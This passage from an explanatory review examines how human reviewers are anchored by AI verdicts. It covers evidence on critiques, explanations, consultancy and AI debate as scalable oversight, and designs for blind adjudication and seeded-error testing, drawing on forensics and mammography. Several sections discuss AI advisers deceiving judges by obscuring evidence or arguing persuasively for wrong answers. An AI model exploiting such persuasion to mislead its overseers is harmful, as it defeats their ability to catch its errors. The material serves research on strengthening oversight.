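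Jain and colleagues compared most of these options on one task, in which paid raters judged whether sentences from a model's responses were accurate. They used the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI rater was least confident. The AI judged only 60 per cent of these correctly, while people working alone judged 69 per cent correctly. Nine other groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output.

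The only display that raised accuracy significantly contained the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out, but no reasoning, verdict or confidence figure. Raters who saw it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with a reported 69 per cent for unaided raters. They scored 79 per cent where the AI's hidden verdict was right and 64 per cent where it was wrong, compared with 71 and 61.5 per cent for unaided raters. Those last two figures imply an overall unaided average nearer 67 per cent than 69, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, no other display helped raters where the AI was right without also hurting them where it was wrong.

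A reviewer who is shown a quotation still has to judge the claim. If a sentence says Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was for physics, a reviewer who reads the official citation beside it will see that the prize was for chemistry, whatever the model concluded. Jain and colleagues note that the AI's evidence may have been sound in many cases where its final verdict was wrong.

Their software guaranteed that each quotation came word for word from a web page, but not that the AI had chosen the right passage. If the AI quotes only a line confirming that Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, the reviewer sees support for the false sentence and nothing against it. Raw search results, which leave the selection to the rater, did no measurable harm in the experiment but did not help either.

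By a later round, the same pool of raters had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy below the unaided level. An organisation that tests a display only once, on new reviewers, could keep using it after it has stopped helping.

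### Questions and nudges

A reviewer who is given questions to investigate has no answer to copy, but the questions are useful only if they lead to the error. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers made no difference to accuracy.

An assistant can also ask questions about the reviewer's own reasoning. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a report by the behavioural research company BIT, describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States faced decisions that tend to bring out well-known biases. Some had no AI, some could open an assistant with a click, and some had to consult it before answering. Another group had an assistant instructed to encourage reflection and not give answers.

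In one scenario, a taxi driver chooses between a route that makes drivers late 11 per cent of the time and one that does so 15 per cent of the time. Without AI, the share of people choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after a bad trip on the better route than after a good one. The assistant that gave direct answers cut this gap to 10 points, significantly smaller than the gap with the reflective assistant. But in a scenario about magazine subscriptions, the same assistant gave incoherent advice and increased the bias it was meant to reduce.

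BIT also ran a version of Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring test, asking how many babies are born each day in the United States. Raising the random figure from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with the answer-giving assistant, which could supply a better number. Participants weren't checking a model's verdict, so the experiment offers only indirect guidance for a review process. Dropout also weakens the comparison, since 35 per cent of the reflective group left before the end, compared with 6 per cent of the group without AI.

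The reflective assistant is close to what behavioural scientists call a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. A later trial by Qazi and colleagues applied nudges to diagnosis with a language model, with 72 physicians taking part. A nudge is easy to add to a review form, but it leaves the model's verdict on the screen, so its effect depends on whether the reviewer is willing and able to check that verdict.

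### Critiques of specific points

A critique points to places in the work and describes what may be wrong there. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a model in the GPT-4 family to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques like those they ranked highly. Because the contractors knew where the inserted bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

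The researchers then asked contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, to write critiques. Some started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They contributed mainly by deleting comments. They added new ones less often, either because CriticGPT had left little to find or because they stopped looking once they had its list.

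Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by rewarding the system for each extra passage it highlighted, but they did not know which setting would help raters most. Checking an invented bug takes time, and a reviewer who believes it may reject good work.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and 24 per cent of these answers received a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The gap doesn't measure the effect of showing the critique, because the 24 per cent comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem. Some contractors may also have marked down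 good answers because the critique sounded right.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether critiques stop people from searching elsewhere. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without help and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

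Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 per cent of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Their final reviews contained a median of 50 per cent of the planted issues, the same as reviews written without help. ChatGPT had supplied 42 per cent on average, so the developers added very little. They reported more minor issues. One serious issue that ChatGPT missed was a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

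Two separate reviews might have found considerably more issues. If a developer working alone finds 50 per cent of the issues, ChatGPT finds 42 per cent, and their misses are independent, the combined list contains 1 − 0.50 × 0.58, or 71 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, since some issues are hard for everyone. Tufano and colleagues recommend running the automated review after the manual one. Their experiment is small, though, and their regression results are compatible with a ChatGPT review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue.

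Starting from an automated review did not save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes when done manually, 56 with ChatGPT's comments and 57 with the complete list, though these differences were not significant. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

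Comments can widen a reviewer's search as well as narrow it. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people notice certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A designer could therefore test a critique that names the types of fault to look for but doesn't point to any line of code.

### Verdicts with explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check beyond the verdict, but its format matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step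 reasoning.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases on which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists who followed a right diagnosis* | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis* | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

*Ranges show the results for correct and incorrect explanations.

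Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The last row supports this only in part, since radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those shown the list, but about as often as those shown a bare diagnosis.

Part of the advantage may also come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list. A regression that adjusted for these differences still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But on cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the list group scored 96 per cent and the step-by-step group 94. The rate at which radiologists followed wrong step-by-step diagnoses is based on just four cases.

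A list of alternatives can anchor a reviewer to the answers it contains, even when it makes no single answer look certain. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. This result matters because a list looks like a natural remedy for anchoring.

Jain and colleagues found more harm from explanations. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts correctly judged 86 per cent of the sentences that the AI had got right, the best result of any display. But where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing a verdict with a confidence figure also did significant harm in those cases, while showing the verdict alone did not. Reviewers may trust a wrong verdict more when they see something that appears to support it.

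Radiologists could check each step against the scan and their training, while most of Jain and colleagues' raters had no special expertise and may have relied on the AI's summary of the web pages. That probably explains some of the difference in results, although no experiment has tested both formats on both kinds of reviewer.

### One adviser arguing for one answer

In consultancy, one adviser tries to persuade a judge to accept an answer assigned by the experimenters, who usually assign the correct answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. The judge can often ask questions in either version and so has more to check than in a fixed explanation, but the adviser still controls much of what the judge learns.

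*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is taking part in a consultancy. Everyday chatbot use is closest to open consultancy, because nobody has told the chatbot which side to take.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested consultancy with questions about stories the judges had not read. When human consultants argued for a wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is harder to catch than a false claim, because a judge cannot check a passage that nobody mentions.

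### How a debate works

Debate adds someone with a reason to mention that passage. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Versions differ, but most follow these steps:

1. The organiser chooses a question with two possible answers and assigns one answer to each debater. The debaters are usually two copies of the same model.
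2. Each debater argues for its answer, with a limit on length.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds. In some versions, the judge can ask questions between rounds.
4. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, decides which answer is right.
5. If the debate is part of training, the debater that convinced the judge receives the reward.

A debate should weaken an anchor for three reasons. A judge who hears both cases has no single verdict to start from. The second argument also supplies evidence against the first, and people anchored on an answer tend not to look for such evidence themselves. And each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the Curie example, the debater arguing that the sentence is wrong would quote the chemistry citation, and the other debater would have no good reply.

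The proposal depends on a true claim being easier to defend than a false one. That may not hold if the truth takes long to explain, or if the judge can't tell which of two technical claims is correct. If both debaters have learned the same falsehood, neither will challenge it. Two arguments of equal length can also make a question look evenly balanced when the evidence strongly favors one side, which can weaken a judge's confidence in a right answer.

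### Experiments with human judges

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges right after debate | Judges right after assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Michael and colleagues found a significant advantage for debate between people but none for debate between AI models. The AI debaters engaged less with each other's arguments than human debaters did. The AI consultants were also so poor at defending wrong answers that judges did better when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, so there was little deception for debate to overcome.

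Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue unopposed, made them less accurate. Once persuasive skill no longer depends on being right, it misleads a judge who hears only one side, but in a debate an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

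Khan and colleagues also used human judges, whose accuracy was 88 per cent after a debate and 60 per cent without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Letting judges speak between rounds made little difference. The 28-point gain overstates what the debate format contributes, because the debaters had the source text and the unaided judges did not, so any adviser who passed on relevant passages would have helped.

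Those judges had little reason to prefer either answer at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific factual claims before and after a debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 per cent with consultancy.

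People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate's lead of about 5 points could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which used questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose significantly after three rounds of debate, from 41 to 58 per cent, but went from 51 to 49 per cent after consultancy.

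The comparison between the two formats is less certain than these changes suggest, because the debate group started 10 points lower. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people and the other had 80. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference in final scores has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −6 to 24. The 58 per cent score is also not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the judges had just read a capable model's best case for the truth. However, more confident judges were right more often. Among everyone who had read a debate, including people who went on to discuss it in groups, 61 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

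Debate is less dependable when the judge is a model. In the same work, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent when it had no instructions about what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79, a change that narrowly missed significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. Carro and colleagues also cite later research in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate is therefore a poor choice for a model judge that can already answer correctly.

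### Why open consultancy is harder to beat

All the consultancy figures above come from advisers who were told which answer to argue for. If that answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent. In real use, a model argues for its own answer, which is often right far more than half the time. A judge who always believes the model can then score well without being able to assess its arguments.

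Rahman and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Combining the cases they report separately, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same for an adviser that chose its own answer, the judge's accuracy would be:

judge's accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which the adviser is right.

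| Adviser is right | Judge's accuracy with that adviser | Accuracy from always believing the adviser |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

Debate scored 70 per cent in that experiment. By this estimate, it beats an adviser that is right half the time, ties with one right 70 per cent of the time and loses by 9 points to one right 90 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because a model may be especially persuasive when it believes its own mistake, which would lower the 37 per cent, and a more accurate model might also debate better.

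Debate may be the better choice if the purpose is to catch the model's errors. Suppose judges reach the right verdict after 70 per cent of debates, whether or not the model's own answer is correct. They would then catch 70 per cent of its errors after a debate, compared with 37 per cent after hearing only the model argue for its answer. But they would also reject 30 per cent of its correct answers, instead of 16 per cent. Debate might therefore suit a process in which an adjudicator examines every rejection, even if final answers would be less accurate without that check.

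Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found this pattern when both the judges and the advisers were models. They let the adviser choose which answer to defend, then compared judges that heard only the adviser with judges that also heard an opponent. The judges that heard an opponent followed the adviser's choice less often. They did slightly worse when the choice was right but were less likely to endorse it when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigned consultancy, in which a single adviser is told which answer to defend, is probably a weak baseline.

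Recchia and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people in a preliminary experiment. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. GPT-3.5 answered three-quarters of the questions correctly when asked directly. Every participant answered each question, discussed it freely with the model, then answered again. Half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the discussion.

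Participants who only chatted with the model were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly below the 75 per cent the model scored alone. Those who also saw both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from either figure. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning did not help.

The arguments did weaken the model's influence. The discussion multiplied the average odds that participants gave to the model's answer by about 5 in the group without the arguments and by about 2.9 in the group with them. Someone who began at 50 per cent would thus end at 83 or 74 per cent, respectively. In an exploratory analysis, people shown both arguments were also more accurate on questions that the model got wrong.

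Seeing both arguments seems to have made people follow the model less, but there was little evidence that they became better at telling when to trust it. In a planned test, the arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. The group that saw both arguments also had a higher average squared error in its stated probabilities (0.376, compared with 0.329).

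Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. Questioning a model can expose its errors, but some apparent successes of oversight happen only because the model's output varies.

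No published trial appears to show a review method beating open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments with human judges, the consultant had to argue an assigned side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because a critic examines a proposed answer and no consultant has to argue for a falsehood. But it mainly tests debate as a way to produce training labels, not as a way to help people. The closest result with people is Jain and colleagues' finding that showing quotations worked better than showing the AI's verdict and confidence. That comparison covered only sentences on which the AI was unsure, and the AI gave no argument for its verdict.

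A harder test than the ones above could use an adviser that developers have trained to be convincing about the answers it chooses. Recchia and colleagues note that this is what Roger, who coined "open consultancy", meant by the term. Such training could make the adviser's wrong answers more persuasive, as it did for Khan and colleagues' consultants.

### Speaking order and the model's preferred side

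When debaters take turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before answering. If the debate ends there, the judge also decides with the second speaker's argument freshest in mind. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which this arrangement biased judges towards the second speaker.

In the debate experiments, both debaters wrote at the same time in each round and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither could reply to an argument that the other had not yet had a chance to defend. One argument still had to appear above the other on the page, so the experiments included each debate in both orders. Adding a closing statement for one side would bring back the advantage of responding last.

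Whether the judge knows which side the model favours can matter as much as the speaking order. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge of a debate as someone who has no prior leaning and does not know the model's preference. Real reviewers often do know it, because they are reviewing the model's own answer. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, participants could press a button to ask the model the question directly, so even those who had read both arguments could find out which answer it preferred. The experiment therefore tested whether a second argument weakens a visible anchor, not what happens when the anchor is hidden.

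A designer can hide which answer the model prefers by replacing "the model's answer" and "the objection" with neutral labels, assigning the labels at random and setting the same length limit for both sides. The quality of the arguments may still reveal the preference. Khan and colleagues observe that models trained on human approval tend to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. If a model argues better for whatever it believes, the judge may follow that belief without seeing the model's verdict. Debate would then look accurate on most questions but fail on those the model gets wrong. Evaluators should therefore record the model's own answer before each debate and report the judges' accuracy separately for the questions it got wrong.

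## How to combine verdicts and test the reviewers in use

Once both reviewers have judged an item, the organisation has to combine their verdicts into one decision. It also needs a way to tell, months later, whether its reviewers are still examining the work.

### A process with a blind adjudicator

The following steps keep the two verdicts independent until the software has compared them:

1. The person and the model judge the same item separately. The model works in a new session that contains only the work and its evidence.
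2. The software saves both verdicts, with the person's confidence, before either reviewer can see the other's.
3. The software compares the verdicts and sends every disagreement to an adjudicator, without waiting for a reviewer to raise it.
4. It adds a random sample of the agreements to the same queue, with nothing to mark them out.
5. The adjudicator judges each item without knowing which verdict came from the person and which from the model.
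6. The software stores every verdict alongside the final one.

If the only choices are "right" and "wrong", the adjudicator can start without seeing either reviewer's verdict, and the adjudicator's own verdict breaks the tie. The adjudicator then can't tell a disputed item from one that the reviewers agreed on and that was sampled for checking. The software should save this first verdict and then show both reviewers' reasons under neutral labels in random order, because one reviewer may have found something the adjudicator missed, such as the official citation for Marie Curie's 1911 prize. Length and style may still reveal which reasons the model wrote, but this is less likely if a form asks each reviewer for one short reason and one source.

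Hiding the source discards some information. In the invented example of 1,000 items, the model is right in 69 per cent of disagreements, which is odds of 2.25 to 1. An adjudicator who is 90 per cent sure that the person is right has odds of 9 to 1 against the model, so the model's record would not change the decision. It would change the decision if the adjudicator were only 60 per cent sure, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The organisation can apply the record after the adjudicator has given a judgement, by letting the model's verdict stand whenever the adjudicator favours the person with less than 69 per cent confidence. The record then can't affect how carefully the adjudicator reads the work.

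### How accurate the adjudicator has to be

In the example, blind review leaves 20 wrong agreements and 260 disagreements. An adjudicator who is right 90 per cent of the time gets 26 of the disagreements wrong, so 46 errors remain. If the person sees the model's verdict first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, 60 agreements are wrong and the adjudicator gets 13 of the remaining 130 disagreements wrong, for a total of 73 errors. Using the model's verdicts without review leaves 100 errors.

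errors left = wrong agreements + disagreements × (1 − adjudicator's accuracy)

| Adjudicator's accuracy | Blind review (260 adjudications) | Model-first review (130 adjudications) | No review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 90% | 46 | 73 | 100 |
| 80% | 72 | 86 | 100 |
| 69% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 124 | 112 | 100 |

The three arrangements tie at 69 per cent because an adjudicator can reach that rate by always siding with the model, which corrects no errors. Below 69 per cent, the adjudicator overturns more correct model verdicts than incorrect ones, so review makes the final verdicts less accurate. Blind review then lowers accuracy the most because it sends the adjudicator the most items.

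Disputed items are probably harder than average, so someone who is right on 90 per cent of ordinary items may do much worse as an adjudicator. An organisation should therefore test its adjudicators on disputed items with known answers.

With a 90 per cent accurate adjudicator, removing each error takes about five adjudications, whether review is blind (260 for 54 errors) or model-first (130 for 27). Blind review needs more adjudications in total but lets the organisation choose which disagreements to refer. If it can handle only 130, it can refer the ones where the person was surest. In a model-first process, the person has already dropped half of the disagreements, and these may include the ones most worth referring.

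### When both reviewers make the same mistake

An adjudicator who sees only disagreements can't correct an error that both reviewers made. The next table holds the person's overall accuracy at 80 per cent and varies how many of the model's 100 errors the person would catch in a blind review.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model errors the person catches | 80 | 50 | 20 |
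| Disagreements | 260 | 200 | 140 |
| Wrong agreements | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Errors left with a 90% adjudicator | 46 | 70 | 94 |
| Adjudicator accuracy at which review breaks even | 69% | 75% | 86% |

In the last column, 1,000 human reviews and 140 adjudications remove only six errors. The process gets worse as the reviewers share more errors, but their agreement rate rises from 74 per cent in the first column to 86 per cent in the last, which could be mistaken for improvement.

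Checking a sample of agreements can reveal this problem. If someone checked 100 agreements without error, they would find on average about three wrong in the first column, six in the second and nine in the third. Finding none would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 3 per cent of all agreements were wrong.

Real checkers make mistakes, and because most agreements are right, a checker who is right 90 per cent of the time would raise many false alarms. Out of 100 agreements in the first column, this checker would challenge about 12, and about ten of those agreements would be right. Each challenge therefore needs a second check before anyone counts it as an error. The second check should use a primary source, because a checker who consults the web page that misled both reviewers will probably confirm their mistake.

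Checking the sample gives an estimate of how many shared errors remain, but it removes only the errors in the sample. If the estimated number is unacceptably high, the organisation can reduce the overlap by giving the person different evidence from the model's, or by replacing the model with one that makes different mistakes.

### Blind verification in forensic laboratories

Forensic examiners decide whether two fingerprints, or two bullets, came from the same source, and a second examiner often verifies the result. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates how often independent examiners make the same errors. Examiners in the study wrongly excluded 8.8 per cent of matching pairs. The researchers estimate that a blind second examiner would contradict 81 per cent of those errors and repeat the other 19 per cent. If the errors were independent,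 the second examiner would repeat about 9 per cent.

The researchers also retested the same examiners months later, and the examiners repeated about 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions. A different examiner is therefore a better check than a second look by the same one, but blinding alone did not make the errors independent.

Many laboratories do not use blind verification at all. Scurich and Albright (2026) argue in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that a verifier who knows the first conclusion tends to reinforce errors and gives a false impression of corroboration. They want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification, but add that researchers still need to establish how well blind verification works.

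The forensic laboratory in Houston introduced blind verification cautiously. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the second examiner in a typical case can see the first one's conclusions. Since November 2015, managers have selected about one case a month in which the software or paperwork hides them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 such verifications. Each time, they discussed the evidence until they agreed, so none of the cases went to a third examiner. But once the examiners know each other's conclusions, discussion can bring back the influence that blinding removed. The junior examiner may simply defer to the senior one, and the record would still show that they agreed.

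Laboratories can also control the order in which a single examiner receives information. Linear sequential unmasking requires the examiner to describe the evidence from the crime scene before seeing anything from the suspect. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method also limits and records any changes the examiner makes afterwards. Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka later extended it to other kinds of expert decisions. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. The expert then receives other relevant information in an order that depends on how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is.

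A review tool could do the same by showing the work first, then the source documents, and the model's reasoning last. It could then require reviewers to give a reason for any change of verdict. The main drawbacks are a more complicated form and some extra time.

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) explains why the checks must be independent. Several imperfect checks rarely all fail on the same case if they fail independently, but in criminal justice, one step often influences the next. An early mistake can then pass through every check and gain apparent support along the way. A mistaken model verdict would do the same if it swayed first the reviewer and then the adjudicator.

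### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening comes closest to the process above and has far more data than forensic science. In much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and an arbiter settles disagreements about whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader did not know the first reader's decision.

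| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readers disagreed, all women | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Readers disagreed after the first recommended recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

If the two groups are comparable, seeing the first reader's recall led second readers to agree in about one in seven of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. That is much less than the half assumed in the invented example. Seeing a decision not to recall had no visible effect. In the researchers' statistical model, second readers recalled about 2.3 per cent of the first-time attenders whom the first reader had not recalled, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. Since first readers clear about 95 per cent of women, a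 second reader would expect an all-clear anyway.

The groups may not be fully comparable, because most centres used either blind or non-blind reading throughout. First readers also recalled fewer women in the blind group (5.09 per cent against 5.35), even though neither group's first readers had an earlier decision to see. The six centres that used both methods had a similar drop in recalls under blind reading, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole result. The difference in cancers detected could be due to chance.

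Blinding had little downside here. It came with about two more disagreements per 1,000 women and about two fewer recalls. The main expense is paying a second reader for every mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that a single reader is the norm in the United States and that European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

The value of blind reading also depends on arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without arbitration, in which blind reading raised the share of cancers detected from 76 to 83 per cent but also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. An arbiter can filter out some of those extra false alarms.

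Screening programmes also check some of the cases on which both readers agreed. A few English centres sent women to arbitration even when both readers recommended recall. Cooper and colleagues looked for cancers diagnosed within the next three years in women whom nobody recalled. An organisation that reviews items with later outcomes, such as loans or software releases, can use those outcomes to find errors that both reviewers made.

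The English software hid the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered", but second readers could still find it in the paper notes. Cooper and colleagues think they rarely did, because they were so busy. A designer should still log any access to the other reviewer's verdict, so that unblinded reviews are not counted as blind.

### AI reviews beside human ones

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, and they cost less than a dollar each. The conference did not run a blind comparison of AI and human verdicts. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which removes an obvious anchor but also prevents software from comparing the AI's verdict with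 a person's.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, 13.8 per cent of the reviewers and more senior committee members who answered about an AI review said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Another 55.6 per cent said it had not. These figures cannot establish how much the AI reviews influenced decisions, because participation was voluntary and every paper had an AI review, which left no comparison group. Experts also often fail to mention an AI's influence, as the trial with data analysts found.

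The survey offers some evidence that people and the AI notice different things. Among the same groups, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. If they are right, a designer would gain from keeping the human and AI reviews separate until both are complete. A conference could test this by randomly choosing some papers on which human reviewers submit their scores before seeing the AI review.

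### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

A blind process can start well and deteriorate, for instance if reviewers get tired or start pasting the items into a chatbot. Seeding the items with known errors shows how many mistakes each reviewer still catches. In a blind process the error itself is enough, but in a model-first process each seeded error should also come with a wrong verdict from the model, to test whether the reviewer resists it.

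Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70 per cent. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 57 to 83 per cent. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, it would be about 64 to 76 per cent. A fall from 70 to 60 per cent between two rounds of 50 errors could easily be due to chance, so a small organisation may have to pool results over several weeks or across reviewers.

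The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If the same reviewers find 63 real errors, the work probably contained about 63 / 0.7 = 90, of which they missed 27. The interval for the catch rate gives a total between 76 and 110. These estimates hold only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

Easy tests can hide reviewers' errors, as forensic testing shows. Firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1 per cent or less on a widely used commercial test, and Scurich and Albright report that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In a 2023 test, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun that had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98 per cent of examiners correctly excluded it. On the other three, 19 per cent of responses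 were false matches.

About half of the responses on those three bullets were "inconclusive". Excluding those, the figures imply that 37 per cent of the definite answers were wrong. A review process also needs a rule for inconclusive answers, since a reviewer who marks every doubtful item "unsure" has neither caught the error nor approved it. Scurich and Albright also object to scoring people against the majority's answer. The same objection applies to seeded errors, because a reviewer may be the only one to notice a mistake.

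The type of error matters as much as its difficulty. To test their AI review system, Biswas and colleagues had one model plant 783 errors in published papers and another judge whether each review had found the error. The full system caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a single prompt. The full system found 76 per cent of errors in technical correctness but only 45 per cent of errors about a paper's significance. One stage had found 53 per cent of the significance errors, so some were lost when a later stage wrote the final review. Counting the errors caught at each step can reveal such losses in a human process too.

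Seeding can also change how reviewers behave. Dror notes that people are more likely to miss rare things. If 1 per cent of real items are wrong, adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 items raises the share of errors to about 6 per cent, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading fewer seeds over a longer period avoids this. The software must also keep a separate list of the seeded items and remove them before anyone uses the work or trains a model on it.

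Planting realistic cases may cost less than organisations fear. The Houston laboratory had significant initial costs for supplies. After that, preparing every kind of planted case except toxicology cost little each year compared with ordinary tests that examiners know about.

### Why a rising agreement rate is a warning sign

In a blind process, improvements in the model can explain only a limited rise in how often it agrees with human reviewers. If a reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, raising the model's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent raises agreement only from 74 to 77 per cent. Even a perfect model would agree with this reviewer on only 80 per cent of items, so if agreement reaches 87 per cent, something besides the model's accuracy must have changed.

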